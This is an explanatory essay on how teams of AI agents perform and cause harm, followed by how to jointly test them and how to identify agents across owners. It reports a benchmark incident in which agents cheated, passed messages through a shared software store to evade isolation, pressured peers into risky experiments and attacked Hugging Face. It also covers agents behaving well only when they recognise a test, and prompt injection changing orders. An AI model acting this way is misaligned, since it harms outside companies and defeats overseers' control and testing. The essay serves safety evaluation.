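Financial analysis suits a team because several agents can search different sources at the same time. In the planning task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which teams tend to gain on work they can split up and lose on closely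 connected steps.

Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks, as might be expected, since partners add little to an agent that is already competent. But one kind of team still gained slightly on the office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best structure in 87% of new cases.

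Kim, Gu and colleagues report that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how often tasks failed. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

The study helps engineers decide whether to spend a fixed computing budget on one agent or several. The researchers therefore gave each team the same total budget as the single agent, and gave every agent the same tools. Agents with different owners each bring their own budget and may have access to different things. A team that does worse than a single agent under equal conditions could still do something that no member has the budget or access to do alone.

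Mixing models from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models in a team, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. Some of the teams combined Anthropic and OpenAI models. The researchers measured how far each team fell short of its best member:

gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score.

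If a team's best member answers 80 questions correctly and the team answers 72 correctly, the team falls 10% short of that member. On five sets of difficult questions, teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. Telling a team which member was the expert helped only a little, because the agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Larger teams diluted the expert's view even more. Human teams usually match their best member once they know who it is, according to earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite.

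Compromise also offers some protection against sabotage. When the researchers instructed one agent to sabotage its team, the team's results barely changed. Such a group would fail to use much of what a dangerous specialist knows, and one malicious member would struggle to mislead it. But it might also overrule a member that objects to a harmful plan, which would undermine Drexler's idea of relying on a critic among the systems. This remains a guess, because Pappu and colleagues tested saboteurs, not objectors.

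The four-firm case is slightly different because it requires combining facts that several agents hold separately. Li and colleagues, whom Pappu and colleagues cite, built 65 tasks of this type and found that leading models fail at them in much the same way as people do. This makes it less likely that agents will knowingly work out a dangerous design from scattered clues. It is less reassuring about the device itself, because A, B, C and D each only have to do their part and pass it on, without agreeing on anything or understanding the whole.

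### What teams of agents have invented

Teams of agents have nevertheless produced new designs in legitimate research. The best-known case is the Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Wu and colleagues introduced in *The Virtual Lab*. One agent acted as principal investigator and led a team of specialists and a critic. The agents discussed strategy in group meetings and worked on specific tasks in individual ones. They designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, against recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that the work took the agents a few days and that two designs showed particular promise in the laboratory.

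People chose the problem, set the agenda and tested the results, and their share of the text is a poor measure of how much that work mattered. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), puts the human contribution at about 1% of the content, but also notes that the quality of the output depends heavily on how people frame the agenda. The two promising designs bound to the variants in laboratory tests, but would need much more testing before they could become treatments.

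The Virtual Lab is stronger evidence that organisation matters than that a team can do what no member can. According to Kim, Kwon and colleagues, teams with specialist roles and a critic developed coherent strategies, whereas teams of generic agents repeated themselves and often failed to agree on a strategy. This comparison is between two kinds of team, so it doesn't show whether a team does better than a single agent. Pappu and colleagues list the Virtual Lab among systems that use copies of the same model. Its immunologist and computer scientist differed mainly in their instructions, so one agent that took each role in turn might have done as well.

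*Nature* published papers on two further systems on 19 May 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) says that its system, Co-Scientist, uses several agents to propose, debate and improve scientific hypotheses. The system's published tests included possible new uses of existing drugs against a form of leukaemia. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that expert scientists guided this work and chose which experiments to run, and that the tests used cells in a laboratory, not patients. The other system, Robin, comes from the research organisation FutureHouse. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Robin's agents proposed hypotheses and experiments, analysed the data and suggested what to test next. Nature Asia (2026) reports that these suggestions led to possible new drug targets, and that both research teams expect a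 scientist always to be involved.

However, people do not have to carry out every physical step. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes ChemAgents, a system that performed six multi-step laboratory tasks and then a seventh in a new laboratory. The tasks were set in advance, so this is evidence that agents can operate equipment, but not that they can invent something and make it without help.

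A stronger test of joint capability would start with a problem that single agents have failed to solve. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) takes this approach in physics. After single agents failed, the researchers formed a team of one lead agent and two "students", which wrote and ran code separately but shared a record of formulas, failures and checks. One agent could propose a formula while another tried to refute it. Such a team may succeed because of the new procedure or the additional computing, rather than because it has several members. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give a single agent the same procedure and computing budget.

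In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents choose research directions by discussing them on shared forums, with no central coordinator. This resembles the network that Tomašev and colleagues describe, but the agents still belong to one system. In each of these research projects, one owner ran the agents and could, in principle, inspect all their work and stop them.

A single AI system can invent something harmful. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reversed the scoring of a drug-discovery program so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within hours it listed thousands of candidates, none of which the team made. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it involved one program with one owner. Researchers have since shown that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is considered safe on its own.

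### What large groups of agents have done

Groups can also develop behaviour that no test of a single member would predict. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded both if they chose the same name from a list. Each agent had a record of only its own recent encounters, yet populations settled on one name. Populations sometimes favoured one name over others even though individual agents showed no preference at the start, and a small group that always chose a different name could change the convention. The experiment was a harmless simulation, and all the agents in a population ran on the same model.

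A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents of one developer attacked a real company. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of them found they could leave messages in a shared software store. Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

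METR judged that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. The main reason was that the group could take more risks, rather than a difference in skills. Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so a lone agent that tried one could lose any chance to use what it learned. In the group, one agent could run the experiment and others could use the result. A coordinating agent assigned hundreds of jobs, and "recruiter" agents looked for members with little budget left and pressed them to run the risky experiments.

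Large numbers also help a group search. Suppose each agent has a 1-in-500 chance of finding a useful fact. A lone agent will almost certainly miss it, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents will find it, and that agent can then share it with the rest in a single message. Something similar happened in the attack. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. The next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and after another agent confirmed the method, hundreds abandoned other work to join in. A thousand similar agents that share their findings can therefore gain a joint capability, just as four specialists with complementary skills can.

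METR could not determine how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that METR studied. They had quickly worked out how to produce the answers that the benchmark wanted, but hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer because they assumed it would also check how they had obtained those answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so the answers would have passed anyway.

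The investigation also has limits. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The size of the message board is well established, but METR's estimates of what the messages were about are less certain.

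Parts of the incident could recur among agents with different owners. The agents communicated through a shared service that nobody had designed for messages, and separate firms also share such services. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task but treated helping their "peers" as a reason to take part.

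Other parts depended on the test, in which all the agents faced the same scorer, so one general method of cheating would have helped them all. Agents that buy materials for one firm and answer customers for another rarely have such a strong common interest. Agents may also be more willing to help copies of themselves than unfamiliar systems, but the incident cannot show whether they are, because OpenAI had trained and was running all of the agents involved. Even so, a mix of owners would offer little protection if their agents all ran on the same model and faced the same obstacle.

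### Harm by agents with different owners

The breach is a documented case of deliberate harmful action by a group of agents, but not of harm caused jointly by systems with different owners. Incident records can obscure that difference. *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, could easily be mistaken for a case with many owners, but OpenAI trained all the agents it describes. Anyone using such a database to estimate how often joint harm occurs should first find out who was running the agents.

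None of the cases described here shows agents with different owners jointly inventing something harmful or deliberately attacking someone. The German petrol stations had different owners, but their software raised margins without inventing anything. On Moltbook, researchers counted attempts to plant instructions rather than joint attacks.

These cases do not prove that such harm has never happened. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face breach because one company held the transcripts and agreed to share them. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 owners, an investigator would have needed records from all of them, and each owner might have seen only one agent behaving oddly for a few days.

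## Testing systems together before they are connected

In a joint test, testers run several owners' agents in one closed environment to find out what they do as a group. The testers can see every agent's messages, actions and results, which is not guaranteed once the agents are in use. Reid and colleagues call the lack of such tests a joint evaluation gap, because each owner can test its own agent but not the system it will join.

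### The procedure

1. List the agents and their links. For each agent, write down its owner, model version, instructions, tools and permissions. Then note every way it can affect another agent, including through a shared tool or a common market.
2. Choose the outcomes that count as harm before the first run. Define each by something measurable, such as a finished object with all three suspect features, or an average price 10% above the competitive level. If the real product is dangerous, use a harmless one that also depends on a combination of ordinary features.
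3. Build a shared sandbox, which is a closed environment with copies of the tools, accounts and data that the agents will use.
4. Run each agent alone on the whole task.
5. Run the group from the same starting conditions, and compare it with the member that caused the harm most often alone.
6. Replace one agent with a hostile one and repeat the runs. Try this in each position, because a hostile supplier can do different damage from a hostile customer.
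7. Record what changes, together with the agents' versions, the number of runs and the date.

*WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve different users, offers a model for the sandbox. Each user has a private workspace with files, a database and records of what the user has approved. All messages and tool calls pass through one gateway, which logs them, and judges read the evidence after the run without interacting with the agents. This design leaves out side channels, such as the software store that OpenAI's agents used in the July 2026 breach. A sandbox should therefore include the shared services that the agents will have once deployed, and testers should check whether the agents start passing messages through any of them.

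That breach also began inside a test, so the sandbox has to contain the agents. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that combining different kinds of sandbox can create a new route for commands or data to escape. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a few permitted actions, and adding more as trust in the controls grows. They also recommend introducing faults, such as delayed replies, contradictory tool results and missing agents, to see whether the group limits their effects or amplifies them.

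Testers ask the agents to produce the harmful outcome to learn whether the group can cause it, and give them ordinary jobs to learn whether it will. Reid and colleagues call these capability and propensity, and note that the less an owner knows about the conditions of use, the more it must rely on capability. If the agents don't produce the outcome when asked, that is evidence that they can't only if they tried. Agents that refuse an open request to build the four firms' device might still build it in four innocent-looking parts.

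### Measuring what the group adds

The group's uplift is the difference between two rates:

uplift = group's rate of harm − highest rate of harm by any member alone.

Suppose the worst single agent causes the harm in 3 of 300 runs and the group causes it in 15 of 300. The uplift is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so the group causes the harm more often than the worst agent does alone. With only 30 runs, a group with the same 5% rate would have a 21% chance of never causing the harm.

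It helps to test the single agent both with its own budget and permissions and with those of the whole group. Comparing the first test with the group's results shows how much harm connecting the agents would add in practice, and the second test helps show where that added harm comes from. If the single agent does as much harm as the group when it has the same resources, the danger lies in the pooled resources, and restricting access will help more than restricting messages.

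Picking the worst of many agents also tends to overstate that agent's rate, which makes the group's uplift look too small. If 20 agents all have a true rate of 1% and each has 100 runs, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will appear to have a rate of 3% or more. The testers should therefore use the first runs to choose the agent and fresh runs to measure it.

Some harms require more than one system. A single pricing agent cannot collude, so a test of several agents should compare their prices with what competing sellers would charge. For a shortage caused by many modest purchases, it is useful to measure how many agents it takes for supplies to run out.

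### How many runs, and which groups

Seeing no harm in 300 runs does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without harm is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If 300 test runs produce no harm, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outcomes is about 1%. A marketplace that handles 50,000 jobs a year could therefore pass the test and still have up to 500 harmful outcomes a year. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 runs without harm.

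The formula fails if the runs are not independent. If 300 runs consist of ten starting situations repeated 30 times each, and the situation largely determines the outcome, the testers have closer to ten independent runs, and the bound is about 26%. Testers therefore learn more from adding different starting situations than from repeating the same ones.

The number of possible groups is a bigger obstacle. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four, and running each 300 times would take about 1.85 million runs. The list of links can reduce this number. If the agents form a chain in which each deals only with its neighbours, only 17 groups of four are connected. If they all trade in one market, every group is connected, and the testers have to narrow the groups by what the harm requires. If there are five agents for each of the four firms' roles, 625 groups contain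 one agent of each kind. If the five agents in each role run on only two models, testers could sensibly start with the 16 combinations of models, although differences in tools and instructions may still matter.

Testing large random groups can reveal harms that this reasoning misses. A random group of ten of the 20 agents includes any particular four about 4% of the time, so after 100 such groups there is a 99% chance that those four have been tested together at least once. When a large group causes harm, the testers can remove agents one by one until the harm stops. However, a single test may not trigger a rare harm, and other agents in the group may suppress it, so the testers still need the groups they chose deliberately.

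### GovSim, a joint test of shared resources

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation that contains most of these steps. Its three settings (a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river) share the same underlying mathematics. Five agents take part for up to 12 simulated months.

In the fishery, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch. They all fish at once, learn what the others caught and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses permanently.

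The agents can take half the stock each month without reducing it, which is 10 tons each from a full lake. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the first catch leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and the third empties the lake.

The main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs that last all 12 months. Piatti and colleagues also measured how long the resource lasted, how much the agents gained, how equally they shared it, how efficiently they used it and how often they took too much. Some failures would not show up in the survival rate alone, since a group could preserve the lake by catching almost nothing or by leaving nearly all of the catch to one member.

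Each model had five runs in each setting, and all five agents in a run used the same model. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource in 53.3% of runs (8 of 15), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Most of the smaller models exhausted it in the first month or two. With so few runs, GPT-4o's true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%, and the ranking of the top three is uncertain.

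Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without any discussion. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, but models that did better on this test kept the resource going for longer. When the researchers stopped the agents from talking to each other, overuse rose by about 22%. An owner who tested only single agents would have learned which model was safer, but not that the group depended on discussion.

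To test a hostile replacement, the researchers let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months and then added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the equality score fell from 94 to 72. The fall in survival is a difference of three runs out of 15, which could easily be chance. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The newcomer was selfish rather than malicious, so a group that survives it might still fail against an agent that tries to destroy the resource.

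A hostile agent can also change how the others behave. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that in a repeated game, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners but only 18% with extortionate ones. Testers should therefore record both the damage the hostile agent does directly and how the remaining agents treat each other after the replacement.

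### Mixed groups and newer models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the fishery experiment, confirmed its main results and then tested groups that combined different models. Groups made up of only DeepSeek-V3 or only GPT-4-turbo agents always lasted 12 months, while groups of only GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed in the first month.

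| Group | Average survival in months | Share of runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | All |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | One in three |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | None |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | None |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | None |

Neither the DeepSeek group nor the GPT-4-turbo group failed when it had no weak members. Including the same weak agent made the GPT-4-turbo group fail but not the DeepSeek group, which usually failed once it had a second weak member. Each combination had only a few runs, but the pattern suggests that testers should keep replacing agents with weak ones until the group fails, rather than stop after one.

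Newer models still have this problem. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round to survive. When fish were plentiful, all agents survived all 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs, or 75% when they could also propose rules and vote on them. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, these figures fell to 0% without voting and 2.5% with it. Rehm's measure is stricter than the original survival rate, so models may have improved even though the percentages are similar.

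The improvement from 52.5% to 75% in Rehm's figures looks significant by itself (p = 0.035), but not after correction for the six such comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). With six independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 26% chance of at least one. A joint test that measures dozens of outcomes in many groups will almost certainly produce false alarms, so testers should try to reproduce any surprising result in fresh runs before they act on it.

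The most recent models also struggle when they have to discover the rules. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two games with hidden rules and no communication. In one game, apples grow back only while others remain nearby, and every team of identical models eventually used them up. Guo and colleagues also put models from five developers into one mixed group. In that group, one cooperative agent could not save the apples, although in the other game it kept a shared river clean to its own disadvantage. Measuring only the group's success would have missed that disadvantage. Each model played only three hidden set-ups per game, with five rounds in each, so the 15 rounds are far from 15 independent runs.

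### Why a test can give the wrong answer

Owners may refuse to supply their agents, because an agent's instructions can reveal its owner's bargaining limits or pricing strategy. As with monitoring, Reid and colleagues propose that the shared agreement make joint tests compulsory. They mention a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data, which is some precedent for rivals working together without exposing everything. An owner could also keep its agent on its own computers and let the testers reach it only through its normal interface. That would protect the instructions, but the testers could not be sure that the owner would later deploy the same agent.

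If the real agents are unavailable, Reid and colleagues suggest simulating a range of plausible ones, for example with copies of the owner's own agent. Copies alone are a poor substitute. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model had to choose different targets without communicating. With randomness turned off, they never succeeded, because they kept choosing the same target and then correcting themselves in the same way. Labelling one leader and the other follower did not help. A test with copies may therefore show collisions that different agents would avoid, or agreement that they would never reach. Models from several developers, with varied instructions, are better stand-ins.

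A sandbox may also lack the incentives that cause the harm. Reid and colleagues note that failures such as tacit collusion and deceptive bargaining arise only when the agents pursue genuinely different goals. The test should use each owner's real objective and last long enough for the agents to adapt. Margins at the German petrol stations took about a year to rise, so a test that simulated a few weeks of trading could have missed the increase. Even the wording of a task can change the result. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but described it as a shared house where the agents had to remove rubbish. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in a month, kept the house habitable for all 12 months.

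Agents may also behave better because they recognise the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes such tendencies as a major practical challenge for safety testing. If an agent recognises the sandbox in 80% of runs and behaves well whenever it does, 300 runs without harm provide only as much evidence as 60, and the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 1% to about 5%. Reid and colleagues recommend telling an agent in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that nobody is monitoring it, with everything else unchanged. A difference in behaviour is a clear warning, but finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agent may have recognised the sandbox whatever it was told.

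Finally, test results go out of date. If 20 owners each update their agent four times a year, one of the agents changes every four or five days on average. Each update affects 19 pairs and 969 groups of four, so retesting every combination is impractical. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a small fixed set of the most dangerous combinations after every update and the full test on a schedule. The agents' surroundings can also change, even if no tested agent does. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that is tested in a marketplace with a handful of others and competes with dozens six months later. They recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour to detect drift, and regularly updating the sandbox to match current conditions.

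### Shared test environments in 2026

Most of the available environments are research software. The code is public for both GovSim, from ETH Zürich and several other institutions, and OpenSocialJax, from researchers at King's College London, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, so anyone can use them to run different models together. In the published experiments, however, the researchers ran every agent themselves. WeClawArena comes closer to separate ownership because it keeps each user's data apart, but its workspaces are part of the benchmark.

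The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage has run for more than a year, gives its agents lasting memory and real tools. Reid and colleagues report that the agents have set up a public contact page and registered themselves in directories so that outside agents can find them. The project is therefore useful for observing how agents behave with outsiders. But the agents' actions reach the open internet, and Sage can stop only its own agents, so the project is not a sandbox.

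A shared arena for competing owners would need to be permanent, resemble real conditions, run for long periods and give all participants access to the results. Reid and colleagues say that several initiatives are developing environments in which agents compete and collaborate, and cite the Scaling Trust programme of ARIA, a British government research funder. They regard the methods as still under research, particularly ways for different organisations to register and enter their own agents. Casper and Mindermann also list adversarial testing of several agents together as a research priority. Until such an arena exists, owners who want a joint test will have to agree on an operator, build the environment themselves and guess how the agents of any owner that stays out would behave.

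## Identifying agents and joining the records of separate owners

Outside a joint test, each owner holds only its own agents' records. To combine these records, an overseer has to know which agents took part and who is responsible for each. An agent's name is poor evidence of either, since any program can use the name of firm C's purchasing agent.

### Tying an agent to its owner

Suppose D's agent in the four-firm case has to decide whether to accept a job from C's agent. D's agent needs an identifier for C's agent, a signed credential that ties the identifier to C, and proof that C authorised this kind of job. D has to check all of these, and C needs a way to withdraw them.

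*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, because thousands of agents can run on the same model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the identifier should link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the organisation that deployed it, and could also lead to further information, such as safety certificates. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. C may know its agent as "buyer-17", but D needs a global identifier that C can match to that name.

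A credential backs up the identifier with cryptography. C's agent holds a private key, a secret number, and C publishes a matching public key. The agent signs its messages with the private key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not to forge a signature. D still needs to know that the key belongs to C, so a party that D trusts, such as a marketplace or a company register, signs a statement saying so. Verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, are a common format for such statements. C's agent stores the credential, and D can check it without contacting the issuer. Some versions let the agent reveal only part of it, for instance that C is a registered company but not where it is based.

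The credential establishes whose agent it is, but not what it may do. South and colleagues propose recording that in delegation tokens, which are signed permissions built on two standards. OAuth 2.0 lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password, and OpenID Connect adds information about who the person is. C's token might allow buyer-17 to spend up to £5,000 on workshop materials until Friday. If buyer-17 gives part of the work to another agent, it can issue that agent a narrower token. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, requires that each delegation grant no more than the delegator holds, and that the recipient check the whole chain of delegations.

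That rule alone doesn't limit total spending. Buyer-17 could issue 20 tokens of £500 each, all well below its own limit, and its helpers could then spend £10,000 together. C therefore also needs to keep a running total of what all the agents under one token have spent.

When an order arrives, D's agent checks the signature, decides whether it trusts the issuer, follows the chain of permissions back to C and compares the order with the limits. The message also needs a timestamp or a single-use number, or somebody could copy a genuine order and send it again.

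Withdrawal is harder because a token's signature remains mathematically valid after C withdraws the token. D can find out by asking C or checking a published list of withdrawn tokens. Otherwise, D will keep accepting the token until it expires. If D relies on expiry and a compromised agent places an order every ten seconds, a one-hour token allows up to 360 further orders and a five-minute token up to 30. But if tokens expire very quickly, uncompromised agents have to stop work whenever the issuer is offline because they can't renew their tokens.

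### Standards in late 2026

Web Bot Auth already covers some of these steps on the public web. It lets an automated program sign each request to a website, so that the website can establish which service sent it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). The service publishes its public key at a known address on its own domain, and the website, or a company that filters its traffic, checks each signature against that key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set up a working group for the protocol in early 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some requests from some of its agents, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on older checks, such as the sender's network address.

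Identifying the service is not enough when many people use it. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts an illustration from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, in which a human assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. If a bank finds that one client is guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

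In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, an identity company, proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation to address this. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it includes a Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. The coalition behind the framework had not named its members. The code's usefulness for detecting joint harm depends largely on whether a user has the same one at every site. If so, the four firms could discover that they share a customer, but any group of sites could also track ordinary users. If each site receives a different code, users have more privacy, but the firms cannot use it to link the customer's four orders.

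Delegation between several agents is less mature. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, points out that OAuth assumes that a person consents at the time and that access passes in a single step from one program to one service. Firms that apply it unchanged to agents tend either to let the agent reuse a person's token or to give it a broad, permanent key. If the agent reuses the person's token, the log doesn't show which of them acted. A newer procedure gives the agent its own token to act on the person's behalf, but the review found no standard format for a chain of delegations.

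The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the problem, starting with the easier cases. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to apply existing standards to agents within enterprises. The first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which excludes open governance. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST followed it with ten design principles that also cover consumers' agents. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access and a log that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet the principles. In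 November its laboratory demonstration was still being planned, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

Owners who share rules can therefore already require identifiers, signatures and short-lived tokens from each other, but they will have to agree on a format themselves for delegation between companies.

### Sybil identities and what a credential cannot prove

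One party can get around any per-customer limit by obtaining many credentials and posing as many independent customers, known as Sybil identities. If a marketplace limits each buyer to 10 kg of a material, someone with 50 identities can buy 500 kg. The identities cost £50 in total at £1 each, but £5,000 if each requires a registered company at £100. An identity check deters a buyer only when the identities cost more than the buyer gains from them. Owners also have honest reasons to run many agents, as some on Moltbook apparently do, so a monitor should count owners rather than agents wherever it can.

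Another approach is to require evidence that a visitor is human. Under a proposed protocol called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a site that has good evidence of this issues anonymous tokens, which the visitor's browser can present to other sites. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* reports that the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox support the protocol, but that it has no launch date. If issuers strictly limit the tokens per person, creating a thousand fake customers will become difficult. But PACT would not expose the customer who divides the device among four firms, because that customer is a real person who would pass all four checks, and PACT's designers intend to prevent sites from using the tokens to track anyone.

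Credentials also reveal little about what an agent is doing. If C's agent obeys a hidden instruction in a supplier's entry, its order for the wrong material still carries a valid signature and stays within the agent's spending limit. A signature proves only that the signer controls a key, so C could register one model and run another, unless D also requires C's hardware to provide evidence of which software is running. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), another paper led by Chan, warns that attackers can steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents. It also notes that an agent could create sub-agents and divide a harmful task among them. A sub-agent's identifier should therefore name the agent that created it.

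Some agents will have no identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that a service that deals only with agents can refuse them. A service that also deals with people will find this difficult, because an agent without credentials can pose as a person.

### The fields of a shared trace

An investigator can use identifiers to find out which agents took part, and a trace to find out what each one did and in what order. Separate owners' records can be joined into a trace only if they share some fields.

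| Field | What an investigator can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Job identifier, which every firm passes on unchanged | Which records at different firms concern the same job |
| Record identifier, and those of the records it builds on | Which step led to which |
| Time, and how accurate the clock is | The order of events |
| Owner, agent, model and software version | Who acted, and with what |
| Delegation token | Who authorised the step, and within what limits |
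| Sender, recipient and hashes of all files | Whether one firm received what another sent |
| Action, tool and settings | What the agent did |
| Assumptions behind a result | When the result stops being valid |
| Checks and human approvals | What each safeguard examined, and what it found |
| Reason for any change to the job | Why the agent departed from the original plan |
| Signature, and hash of the previous record | Whether anyone has altered the log |

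A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and the slightest change produces a different one, so two firms can confirm that they handled the same drawing by comparing hashes, without showing the drawing to anyone. If every record contains the hash of the one before, changing an old record breaks the link to all later ones, but these links don't reveal records that an owner never wrote. Clock accuracy also matters because agents act quickly. If two firms' clocks differ by two seconds and an agent replies within half a second, the reply can appear to come before the question.

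Suppose an inspector finds the device in D's workshop, and all four firms have kept these records. D's record contains the material, the configuration file and the job identifier, and identifies C's agent as the sender. C's record shows that its agent built the configuration file from B's results and replaced the standard material with a cheaper one. B's record contains its result, which was a safe setting, and its assumption that D would use the standard material. A's record contains the shape and the customer's brief. The inspector can see that C's substitution invalidated B's safety result. C's stated reason also helps show whether the substitution came from the customer, the agent itself or a planted instruction.

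If C's records are missing, the inspector still knows that C stood between B and D, because B's record names C as the recipient and D's names C as the sender. But C's agent turned B's results into a new configuration file, so the hash of what B sent doesn't match the hash of what D received, and only C's records would show that one came from the other. The inspector can still match B's record to D's if C passed on the job identifier, but if C gave the job a new number, the inspector has to search all the jobs that C handled between the two records, about 20 for each working day at 5,000 jobs a year.

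Even with the job identifier, the inspector cannot tell whether C's agent changed the material as part of a planned crime, because of a prompt injection, or by accident. The supplier's invoice would confirm the purchase, and an old copy of the registry might contain the hidden line, but neither would prove that the agent acted on that line.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

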